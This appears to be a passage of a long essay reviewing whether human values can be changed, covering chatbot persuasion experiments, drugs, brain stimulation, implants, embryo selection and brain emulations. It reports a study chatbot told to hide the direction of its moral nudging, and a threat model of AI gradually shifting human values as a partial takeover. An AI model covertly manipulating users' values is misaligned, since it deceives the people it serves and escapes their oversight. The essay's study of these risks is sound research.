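The way AI persuades also gives some reason to doubt that it changes values. In the 2025 experiments, some models used moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds. This persuaded people less than the simple instruction did. Supplying facts worked better than appealing to values, which is in any case very different from changing them. But information, true or false, can change values indirectly. Someone who reads about the lives of farm animals may come to care about them, and someone who hears enough invented stories about a minority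 may stop caring what happens to its members.

### Two weeks in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgements. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, read eight short cases, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After four of the cases, they discussed the act with a chatbot for five minutes. After the other four, they chatted with a different bot about topics such as cats and dogs.

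If a participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency by bringing up motives, pressure or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot pointed to neglected duties and harm. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. Participants then rated the same act again, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 people contributed to these averages, because the others had rated none of the relevant cases below 5. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the changes during that time were too small to distinguish from chance.

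Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. The researchers conclude that people did not notice the influence, though they did not ask participants directly.

### How much is regression to the mean?

A rating of 8 often reflects a stern mood as well as a stern opinion. If the mood has passed when the person answers again, the rating falls without anyone having persuaded them. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is an obvious worry here because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up. The expected size is

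expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Suppose the mean is 6 and ratings two weeks apart have a correlation of 0.7. A first rating of 7.5 would then fall to about 7.05, and one of 3.2 would rise to about 4.04, with no chatbot involved. That would be about two thirds of the fall and more than half of the rise that Teng and colleagues found after two weeks. The correlation of 0.7 is only an example, and steadier ratings would regress less.

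Regression to the mean cannot explain the immediate effect. The team split the cases that participants had not discussed into those with high and low first ratings, and neither group's ratings changed within the session. After two weeks, however, the high ratings for these undiscussed cases had fallen too.

The team tested durability starting from the rating given just after the conversation. Persuaded ratings stayed down while comparable unpersuaded ones fell, but this could also mean that the unpersuaded ratings were catching up. The flat average across all the undiscussed cases does little to rule this out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups.

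Another difficulty is that the comparison conversations were about a different subject, so they don't rule out the possibility that five minutes of thinking about a case with a neutral partner would also make an extreme judgement more moderate.

### A shift that lasted minutes

Rahman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning 200 American adults to four groups. Three groups discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the fourth read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and these did not mention any values.

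Participants wrote advice for the person facing the dilemma and filled in part of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. They did this before the conversation, after it, and again after another dilemma without AI. On a six-point scale, those who had talked to a chatbot moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal aims and away from social ones, compared with those who had read the text. The chatbot users mostly gave more weight to achievement and power. After the dilemma without AI, which took about six minutes, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small lasting difference.

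The researchers compare the effect to that of a magnet near a compass, which turns the needle only until someone takes the magnet away. An effect that lasts a few minutes can still matter, since people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision.

The conversations also lasted nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma might have caused some of the shift.

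### Why the results differ

One of the two chatbots argued for a particular change in each judgement and the other avoided taking sides, so it would not be surprising if only the first had a lasting effect.

The studies also measured different things. Teng's participants judged the same eight acts each time. A student who had heard that the teacher was exhausted might remember this two weeks later and judge him more kindly, without caring any less about children or discipline. Nobody asked the students about a new case to see whether they had become more lenient in general. Even their views on how much punishment the same people deserved hardly changed with their moral judgements, and there was no reliable overall effect on those views after two weeks. This is not enough evidence to call the result a change in "human moral values".

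Rahman's questionnaire measured general aims, which are closer to what Schwartz means by values, and used different portraits each time, so people had less opportunity to repeat a remembered answer. The two studies are compatible if a chatbot can change someone's view of particular cases for weeks but usually changes their general priorities only briefly. Panel surveys and studies of propaganda suggest the same division between opinions and values, though two modest experiments cannot establish it.

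### Changing values without AI

General priorities can change for longer when someone deliberately tries to change them. In the late 1960s the psychologist Milton Rokeach showed American students that their classmates ranked freedom well above equality, and suggested this meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. As he reports in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), these students still ranked equality higher than a control group did more than a year later. They were also more likely to respond to a letter from a civil rights organisation inviting them to join. Students may have guessed which answers Rokeach wanted, but the letter did not mention his experiment.

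Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube later turned the idea into a half-hour television programme, which they describe in *The Great American Values Test* (1984). Weeks after the broadcast, people who had watched without interruption gave more money to related causes than people who had not seen it, but the two groups may already have differed before the broadcast.

More recent experiments have used milder exercises. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv led participants through half an hour of tasks that encouraged them to find their own reasons for caring about others. According to Rahman and colleagues, the effect was still detectable four weeks later. They also cite a review of 25 experiments, which found that such exercises have small to medium effects on the priorities people report.

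The Hong Kong effect is not remarkably durable compared with these results, and Rahman's shift was very brief for its size. The contrast suggests that the method matters more than whether a machine delivers it. Rokeach made people dissatisfied with themselves, and Arieli and colleagues had participants do the persuading themselves. A chatbot could use either method. For example, an assistant that remembered months of conversations could tell its user that she talks about her family constantly but has turned down every invitation to see them. That might be a cruel trick or an honest observation that helps her reflect, depending partly on whether it is true and why the assistant brings it up.

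### How small effects could add up

A small effect might still matter if people talked to an assistant every day. Suppose each conversation shifts a person by s points, and a fraction f of the shift remains when the next conversation begins. If this continues for long enough, the total shift just after a conversation settles at

S = s / (1 − f).

About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If influence fades at that rate, and each conversation moves the person by a single point, the result depends heavily on how often they talk:

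| Conversations | Fraction left at the next one | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.40 | 1.7 points |
| Weekly | 0.81 | 5.2 points |
| Daily | 0.97 | 33 points |

The last figure is almost certainly too high, because a nudge probably has less effect once someone has heard it many times. The shift would also shrink by 60 percent within a month after the person stopped using the assistant. In the simple model of drift, daily use is a steady push that doesn't move the resting point.

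The ten-month results make this less certain. If the AI's effect shrank by 60 percent a month, almost none would be left after ten months, but 14 percent remained. The two results come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but part of the effect may fade much more slowly than the rest. If each conversation left a permanent shift of 1.9 points, ten conversations would add 19. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether effects accumulate this way, since most of their participants' conversations were on different issues.

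A separate problem arises when many people get advice from the same model. If a million people each ask a different friend, some friends favour ambition and others favour family, and most of these leanings cancel out. If they all ask one model, its leaning affects all of them. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even if such a model raised the population's average on some value by only 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would grow by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 2.9 percent. A movement that recruits from the extremes would then have more potential members.

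Even with several AI companies to choose from, people who switched models to escape one company's influence might get much the same influence from another. In Rahman's experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction around Schwartz's circle of values. Rahman and colleagues suspect that this reflects the individualism of the rich Western societies whose values, according to many earlier studies, commercial models tend to express.

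Writing assistants can shift people's opinions less noticeably. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer wrote more in favour of that answer, and the opinions they stated afterwards leaned the same way. In later experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe, most people did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. People partly infer their opinions from what they have written, so an assistant that finishes their sentences may also affect those opinions.

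Stories written with AI ideas resemble each other more than stories written without them. Rahman's participants, however, moved in a common direction without their advice becoming more similar or their value priorities converging on one ranking. A society could therefore keep all its variety of opinion while its average values shifted, and anyone who checked only for conformity would miss the shift.

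All the participants in these experiments were adults, whose values are mostly settled. Children who ask an assistant about quarrels, homework and pocket money have no settled outlook to return to. If the assistant leans one way, its influence may become part of the outlook they keep as adults, much as the influence of Nazi schooling seems to have done for Germans born in the 1930s. An assistant could have this effect without a political aim if it gave millions of children similar answers for ten years and their parents and friends rarely offered different ones.

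### Stronger and stickier ideologies

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI would strengthen ideologies by helping them recruit outsiders and keep existing members. He imagined chatbots that persuade people, feeds that select what they read, and "coaches" that listen to a conversation and tell a human what to say next. Earlier propagandists learned slowly from vague signs of success, whereas such tools could learn from millions of conversations at once. Large movements would have more money and data, so they could build better tools, attract more people, and collect still more data.

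Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion tools to lead to fewer ideologies, each more united and with fewer breakaway groups. He later accepted that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became stickier, or harder to leave. A sticky ideology is a step towards value lock-in, because members with doubts can get an instant, well-informed answer to each one. He thought that the tools and people's defences would both improve gradually, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together, and did not predict sudden mass conversion.

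Experiments since then support parts of this argument. AI does out-persuade experts, and some models can become more persuasive when a second model, trained on past conversations, chooses their replies. But personalisation has mattered less than he expected, and most of the measured effect fades. The experiments have also mostly tested attempts to change people's minds. Keeping someone in a movement they already like is probably easier, since friends and habit also encourage them to stay.

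AI systems might also have unusual values of their own to promote. According to *partial value takeover without world takeover*, an AI could gradually shift human values through writing, videos and social media, and might be more likely to succeed that way than by risking everything on an attempt to seize power. It would not need to hide its motives.

Human nature could still limit what such an AI or ideology achieves. One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that persuaders have to compete, so anyone who wanted people to devote their lives to making paperclips would lose to someone offering values that humans find more attractive. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but replied that attractive values need not be good ones. Loyalty, revenge and national glory, for example, have long attracted followers. He added that technology partly determines which values people find attractive.

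### Would rival persuaders cancel out?

If every party, church and company had equally good AI, their efforts might cancel each other out. Such cancelling may be one reason ordinary campaign contact barely changes how Americans vote in general elections. But it would happen only if both sides reached the same people with similar force. If a voter heard an AI on one side and a champion debater on the other, and the two effects simply subtracted, she would still end up more than 4 points closer to the AI's side, based on the 2026 figures. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access would not guarantee an equal contest, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

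Values that nobody campaigns on are a harder case. Organised groups campaign on both sides of abortion, but none defends patience against ambition. If every assistant leaned slightly towards ambition, that bias might face no organised opposition.

Another common reply is that people discount anyone they know is trying to persuade them, which fits Mercier's account of careful listeners. But according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, telling people that an AI wrote a message has not so far made it less persuasive. An "AI" label may be too weak a test, since it does not reveal who is paying for the message or what they want. People might be much warier of a chatbot that announced it was working for a foreign government. They have less reason to be wary of an assistant that helps them with their tax return and occasionally discusses politics.

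A better reason for calm is that people can decline to talk to a chatbot, or close it if they find it preachy. The participants in these experiments were paid to read political arguments for 14 minutes, which few people would do in their spare time. Being able to leave protects people from an AI that only argues, but protects them less from one they consult for other reasons.

### What nobody has measured

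No published experiment appears to have used AI to argue for a change in people's general values and then checked months later whether the change lasted. The large studies of persuasion measured opinions, Teng's chatbot targeted judgments about single cases, and Rahman's was not meant to persuade. It is also unknown whether, over several years of daily use, AI's influence builds up, fades as people get used to it, or provokes resistance.

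A good test would give several thousand people an AI assistant for a year. A randomly chosen half would get one whose advice leaned slightly towards a single value, such as tradition. Researchers would measure everyone's values and behaviour before the year began, when it ended, and a year later. If the two groups still differed at the last measurement, the assistant might have changed people's values lastingly rather than just influencing them while they used it. The researchers would then have to tell the participants what had happened and ask whether they approved, but some would be judging the experiment by the values it had given them. An ethics committee might well refuse permission for that reason.

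## Can values be changed by acting directly on the brain?

Brain disease can change a person's values directly, whereas a chatbot or textbook can change them only through what she reads and thinks about. Frontotemporal dementia destroys nerve cells at the front and sides of the brain, usually in middle age. In *Neuroanatomy of the Self* (2001), Bruce Miller and colleagues reviewed 72 patients with the disease and found seven whose political, social or religious values, or taste in clothes, had changed dramatically. One woman, a lifelong conservative, became an animal-rights activist who hated conservatives.

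Physical changes to a brain can therefore alter general values. But nobody could have chosen the result, and the other 65 patients with the same disease did not change in this way.

### What a deliberate edit would require

Suppose a government wanted to make a man care more about the people close to him, a value Schwartz calls benevolence. Its scientists would have to know how brains represent benevolence, then find and read that representation in his brain, since each person learns such ideas separately and may store them in different cells. They would have to strengthen it without disturbing his memory, mood or other values, and check that he had become more caring and had not just learned what to say. To change a society, they would have to do all this for millions of people.

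Scientists have barely started to work out which connections in the brain an editor would have to alter to change someone's values. In *The Importance of Actions and the Worth of an Object* (2012), Tobias Brosch and colleagues scanned people's brains while they rated how much various values mattered to them. Activity patterns in two regions helped distinguish which type of value a person was considering, and activity elsewhere rose with the importance the person gave it. But each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so it does not show the individual connections involved.

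Between the 1930s and the 1950s, surgeons cut connections to the frontal lobes in about 40,000 Americans with mental illness, without first locating or decoding anything in their brains. Many patients became calmer, but many also lost their initiative and much of their feeling for other people. Walter Freeman, the chief promoter of these lobotomies, could perform one in about ten minutes because he made no attempt to be precise.

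### Citalopram and the price of a shock

Drugs can reach far more people than surgery can, and the common antidepressant citalopram affects moral judgement within hours. It prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. For *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, another drug and a placebo on separate occasions. After taking citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers of money from another player, when rejection would have cost both players money. Both results suggest a greater reluctance to do harm.

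A larger experiment put a price on this reluctance. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo. Each person then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Leaving aside a correction for people's special dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the choices as

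ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

Here ΔV is how attractive a person finds an option that brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, and κ is her aversion to harm. She accepts any number of shocks for a profit if κ is 0, and gives up large sums to avoid a single shock if κ is close to 1.

People on the placebo wanted about 35 pence for each extra shock to themselves and 44 pence for each shock to the stranger. People on citalopram wanted 60 and 73 pence. The drug did not change their pain thresholds, and mood did not explain the effect.

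Citalopram probably made people more averse to harm of any kind, because it increased their reluctance to hurt themselves about as much as their reluctance to hurt a stranger. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, changed how people weighed harm to others against harm to themselves. In a second group of 86 volunteers, those on the placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, while those on levodopa showed no clear difference. That is closer to a change in values, but the evidence for it only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

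Drugs that act on other chemical systems shift moral judgements in the same direction as citalopram. *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) found this with propranolol, which blocks some effects of noradrenaline. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a trial with 180 people in which the hormone had a similar effect and increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm. If such different drugs all make people condemn the same acts, they may be changing how alarming those acts feel rather than one particular value. Findings about oxytocin, however, have often failed to replicate. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, 2020) tested the well-known claim that it makes people more trusting and found no overall effect in 677 participants.

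These experiments all tested people soon after they took a drug, but longer treatment can change a person's general disposition. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (2009), Tony Tang and colleagues found that depressed patients who took paroxetine, a drug similar to citalopram, became less neurotic and more extraverted than patients on a placebo, even when their depression had improved by the same amount. About 8.7 million people in England, roughly 15 percent of the population, received an antidepressant in 2023–24. If these drugs strongly altered what people care about, doctors and families would probably have noticed by now, though they could easily miss a small change.

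Drugs that imitate dopamine can create strong desires. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010) that 17 percent of patients taking such drugs had problems with compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7 percent of other patients. The sample of 3,090 people makes this some of the firmest evidence that a drug can change what people want. But the cravings vary between patients, and a doctor cannot choose which one the drug will produce.

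John Harris and Sarah Chan, quoted in *Normal Human Variation*, think education, the influence of parents and friends, and moral reasoning are more reliable ways to improve people's conduct than any pill so far. The drug experiments provide little evidence against this view.

### Magnetic pulses and bad intentions

Doctors can disturb a chosen part of the brain without surgery by sending magnetic pulses through the skull. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) aimed the pulses at a region behind the right ear that helps people work out what others believe and intend. In two experiments with about 20 participants in total, people relied less on intentions when they judged an act. They became more lenient towards someone who had tried and failed to harm another person, such as a woman who puts sugar in a friend's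 coffee, thinking it is poison.

This need not involve any change in values. A participant may have condemned malice as strongly as before but found it harder to take the woman's malice into account.

Later studies also found that the region matters, but they differ on how. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses. According to a table in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one electrode arrangement reduced blame for failed attempts to cause harm, while the reverse arrangement increased blame for successful ones. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgements of attempted harm and sometimes those of accidents.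 They suggest that the region has several functions and that different methods interfere with different ones.

*tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, which combines many experiments that applied electric current to the brain, finds that current in one direction makes people more generous and cooperative, and in the other direction less so. It finds little sign that researchers had left failures unpublished. But it did not detect that the effect depended on which part of the brain was stimulated, which is odd if the current acts on a specific circuit for kindness. *Cerebellar non-invasive stimulation of social and emotional mentalizing*, a similar analysis of work on the cerebellum, estimates that five studies with negative results are missing from one group of experiments.

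### Do psychedelics change what people believe?

Psychedelic drugs might have effects that outlast the drug. In *Mystical Experiences Occasioned by the Hallucinogen Psilocybin* (2011), Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths studied 52 people who had never taken such drugs. Participants who had a mystical experience on psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, scored higher afterwards on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for art and new ideas. The increase was still present more than a year later.

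Controlled trials have mostly failed to confirm that psychedelics increase openness. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* points out that MacLean's team pooled two trials with different doses, and that the earlier trial found no significant change by itself. A later placebo-controlled trial by another group found no significant effect on openness after a month, although the same group had reported an increase in a study without a placebo. In a trial comparing psilocybin with the ordinary antidepressant escitalopram, openness rose about equally in both groups, by 0.23 and 0.28 on the scale reported in *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*. Recovery from depression could explain much of this increase.

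Openness is a personality trait rather than a value. Laura Parks-Leduc, Gilad Feldman and Anat Bardi found in *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015) that it correlates at about 0.5 with the value of self-direction, so an increase in openness would at best be indirect evidence that someone's values had changed.

Beliefs about the nature of reality may be easier to change. Timmermann and colleagues (*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, 2021) surveyed 866 people who planned to attend psychedelic ceremonies. After the ceremonies, people were less inclined to think that everything is physical and more inclined to think that consciousness is present throughout nature. The shift lasted at least six months. The survey had no comparison group, but the researchers found similar changes in a small controlled trial. However, *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*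 cites a more recent study by Nayak and colleagues that followed people over time and found little or no change in such beliefs.

Much of what people take from a psychedelic experience may depend on the setting. Timmermann and colleagues found larger shifts in people who were already more impressionable. In *LSD Enhances Suggestibility in Healthy Volunteers* (2015), Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that ten volunteers responded more vividly to suggestions on the drug. A sect could use psychedelics to make its teaching more persuasive, but the values would have to come from the teaching. The CIA tested LSD for mind control in the 1950s and 1960s, and the chemist in charge, Sidney Gottlieb, eventually judged such substances too unpredictable to be useful.

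### Electrodes and personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that can deliver a steady train of pulses for years, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Catharine Lewis and colleagues interviewed patients and their families before and after the operation for *Subjectively Perceived Personality and Mood Changes* (2015). Six of 27 patients said their personality had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers said the patient's had. It is hard to know how much of this the stimulation caused, because doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, the disease progresses, and someone who can suddenly move again may start to live differently. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Mariano Viaña and Christian Ineichen argue in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2021) that ethicists have built a large debate on very little first-hand evidence.

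Some individual cases are harder to dismiss because the change disappears when the stimulation stops. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys, 2014) describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Cash's music after surgeons placed electrodes in part of his brain's reward system. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this result, and another patient with electrodes in the same place could not expect it.

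### Writing a memory into a mouse

The clearest case of writing chosen content into a brain comes from an experiment on mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) made mice afraid of a box where nothing bad had ever happened to them.

The researchers started with genetically modified mice and injected a virus into the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Together, the modification and the virus made nerve cells sensitive to light if they were active, except when a drug in the food blocked the process. The researchers withdrew the drug, let the mice explore box A, then restored it. The next day they put the mice in box B and gave them electric shocks to the feet while shining light into their brains through implanted fibres. The light reactivated the cells that had been active in box A, and the mice came to associate that box with the shocks.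 When returned to box A, they froze in fear, but they did not freeze in the unfamiliar box C.

Ramirez and colleagues first compared eight of these mice with six whose cells did not respond to light. They got the same result in a second test with eleven treated mice and two control groups, of twelve and nine. The method failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. In the region where it worked, the groups of cells activated by two different boxes overlapped by about 1 percent, compared with about 30 percent in CA1. The researchers suspect that CA1 also stores information in the timing of signals, which a simple flash of light cannot reproduce.

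Other researchers have taken the technique further. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that explored a box at 17 days old, an age when mice normally form memories they later forget. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers reactivated the cells involved in that memory while giving the mice shocks in a different place. The adult mice then froze when they were put back in the original box. In *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the cells that detect a certain smell together with pathways that signal reward or aversion, without using real shocks. The mice then sought or avoided that smell, although they had never encountered it.

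A human value would be much harder to write into the brain. Ramirez and colleagues could label whichever cells were active at a known moment, so they never had to decipher a memory. But a person usually develops a value such as loyalty to her friends over years, rather than at a single moment. The value also affects her choices in situations she has never met, and it probably shares many cells with her other concerns. The technique also requires surgery and genetic changes to brain cells. In humans, researchers have so far used light-sensitive proteins mainly to try to restore sight, by treating cells in the eye.

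### Choosing genes for temperament

Parents could influence a child's temperament before birth by choosing among embryos or editing them. Twin studies show that genes affect temperament, but single genes have very small effects. *Moral judgment and hormones* reports a study that tested 25 variants of the oxytocin receptor gene and linked only one to people's answers to moral dilemmas. The link reappeared in a second sample but would account for less than 3 percent of the differences between people. Marsh, Crowe and colleagues (2011), in *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, linked a serotonin gene to reluctance to harm an innocent person, but the study was small. That gene was a famous candidate for explaining depression until Richard Border and colleagues, in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses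 for Major Depression* (2019), tested it and 17 others in very large samples and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

Researchers now add up thousands of variants into a single score. If parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain = i × √(R²/2),

in standard deviations of the trait. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts, and i is how far the best of the embryos typically stands above their average. The division by two reflects the fact that siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. With ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If the score predicts 4 percent of the differences in some personality trait, the gain is 1.54 × √0.02, or 0.22 standard deviations. In practice it would be smaller, because not every embryo leads to a birth.

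Even if every family took part, the population would change slowly. The first selected children would take 18 years to reach adulthood. If 15 percent of adults were replaced over the following decade, the adult average would rise by 0.15 × 0.22, or about 0.03 standard deviations, nearly thirty years after the programme began. At 0.22 standard deviations per generation, moving the average by a full standard deviation would take more than four generations, though better scores would speed this up.

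Gene editing could in principle achieve more in one generation. But if each variant changes a trait by 0.02 standard deviations, a change of one standard deviation requires about 50 accurate edits, and many of those variants also affect other traits. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had targeted a single gene, and the edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy.

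### What implants could read and write by late 2026

Brain implants have become good at reading attempted speech. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) that Casey Harrell, a man paralysed by motor neurone disease, could communicate through 256 electrodes with about 97 percent of words correct. By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In September, Paradromics (2026), an American implant company, announced that the first participant in its trial had chosen her own words and spoken to her grandchildren by telephone. It also reported that her brain activity differed between speech she attempted and speech she only imagined. These are a company's claims about one person, but *Inner Speech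 in Motor Cortex* (2025), by Erin Kunz and colleagues, had already described decoding some imagined sentences from people with implants.

A device that can decode the sentence "I love my country" from someone's brain activity cannot measure how much that person would sacrifice for it. Its electrodes sit in areas that control speech, so they pick up something closer to unspoken words than to motives.

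Writing to the brain is cruder than reading from it. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, in *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations* (2021), gave a paralysed man feelings of touch in his hand by stimulating his brain, which helped him control a robotic arm. In *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation in an Individual With Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2021), Katherine Scangos and colleagues spent days finding a pattern of brain activity that accompanied one woman's worst symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. Her implant then delivered a short burst of current when it detected the pattern. It could detect a state, alter it and check again, which is most of what an edit requires, but the state was a mood rather than a value, and the doctors had to work out the settings for her alone.

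Few people have such devices. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) notes that the studies are small, share some patients and have incomplete long-term follow-up. Reported harms include neurological and wound complications, and people can lose a function they have come to depend on. Tu concludes that doctors should not yet treat any type of implant as generally safe.

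### Which methods could change a society?

None of these methods can yet edit a chosen human value, and the more precise ones are the hardest to use on many people.

| Method | What it can change | How long it lasts | Could it reach a population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants and similar drugs | Mood, caution, reluctance to harm | Hours after one dose, longer with treatment | Yes, millions already take them |
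| Magnetic or electrical stimulation | How people weigh intentions, perhaps generosity | Usually minutes | With difficulty, one session at a time |
| Psychedelics | Perhaps beliefs, depending on the setting | Perhaps months | Possibly |
| Deep brain stimulation | Movement, mood and drive, sometimes tastes | While the current runs | No, it needs surgery |
| Light-controlled memory cells | Fear of a place or liking for a smell, in mice | At least days | No |
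| Embryo selection | Inherited temperament | A lifetime | Over several generations |

Memory editing comes closest to targeting a particular value, because it works on specific content. A future version would need to find cells that nobody had labelled in advance. Implants might eventually help find them, but they now record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells.

A government that wanted results sooner would do better to change people's general disposition and use schools to teach specific values. A drug that made everyone more anxious about breaking rules could make obedience easier to teach, but people would still have to learn which rules to value. Most drugs would have an effect only while people kept taking them. Embryo selection is slower but could change the level at which a value settles in the long run. In the model of children who learn from adults, suppose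 selection lowered each child's prior probability of caring about strangers from 0.8 to 0.7. The share of people who cared would eventually settle at 70 percent instead of 80, even if nobody knew where in the brain that value was located.

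## What would change if minds could be copied, merged or edited like software?

Nobody can yet edit a chosen human value, partly because doctors work on living tissue, which they cannot copy, pause or restore from a backup. An emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain, would allow all three. Nobody has made one, so what follows about emulations depends on technology that may never exist.

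### What an emulation requires

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two ways of moving a mind out of a biological brain. Doctors might replace parts of the brain gradually, or scan the whole brain and load the result into a computer. Either way, engineers would need to know how each kind of nerve cell responds to its neighbours and changes during learning, and have computers fast enough to simulate billions of these cells. They would probably have to simulate a body too.

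In *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the roughly 140,000 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how the cells behave. A roadmap published in 2008 suggested that emulating a human brain might be feasible by mid-century, but it estimated what computers and scanners could do if the neuroscience succeeded.

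Philosophers also disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original (Häggström, 2021, *Aspects of Mind Uploading*). An emulation could change a society's values whatever the answers are. If it made the choices the original person would have made and did much of the society's work, its aims would help determine what the society did.

### Human values without the usual obstacles

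An emulation of a woman who loved her children and distrusted politicians would start out loving and distrusting the same people. Its values would therefore begin well within the human range. As Hanson has remarked, it would also inherit her human capacity to change, so its values could keep drifting as people's values ordinarily do.

But changing them on purpose would be much easier. Every connection in an emulated brain would be a number in a computer's memory, and an engineer could alter it without opening a skull. She would still need to understand what the numbers do to know which of the trillions to alter.

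She could make up for some of this ignorance by trial and error. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the edits she can think of makes an emulation more obedient without damaging it. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is about 95 percent for 30,000 attempts. Surgeons could not operate on 30,000 people to find one success. An engineer could run 30,000 copies of the same emulation at once, keep the best and delete the others. Each of the others might be a person by any reasonable standard, and many would be in a terrible state before she deleted them.

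Testing would also be more thorough. An engineer could put fresh copies of one emulation through thousands of staged situations, and no copy would know about the other tests, whereas a human who wants to seem loyal can remember what the last examiner asked.

Copying would also stop childhood from slowing value change. A new human takes about 18 years to grow up and uses her own dispositions to fill in what her teachers leave unclear. In the model of children who learn from adults, this imperfect learning pulls a population back towards values that suit human nature. Copying an adult emulation would not produce this pull, because the copy has nothing to learn and so no gaps to fill.

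### One edited copy

Imagine a society of one million emulations, and suppose an employer edits one more so that it values obedience 3 standard deviations more than the average. He duplicates it, and every week he duplicates all the edited copies again. After k weeks their share of the population is

2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 1,000,000).

| Weeks | Edited copies | Share of all emulations | Rise in the average |
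|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.003 standard deviations |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% | 1.5 |
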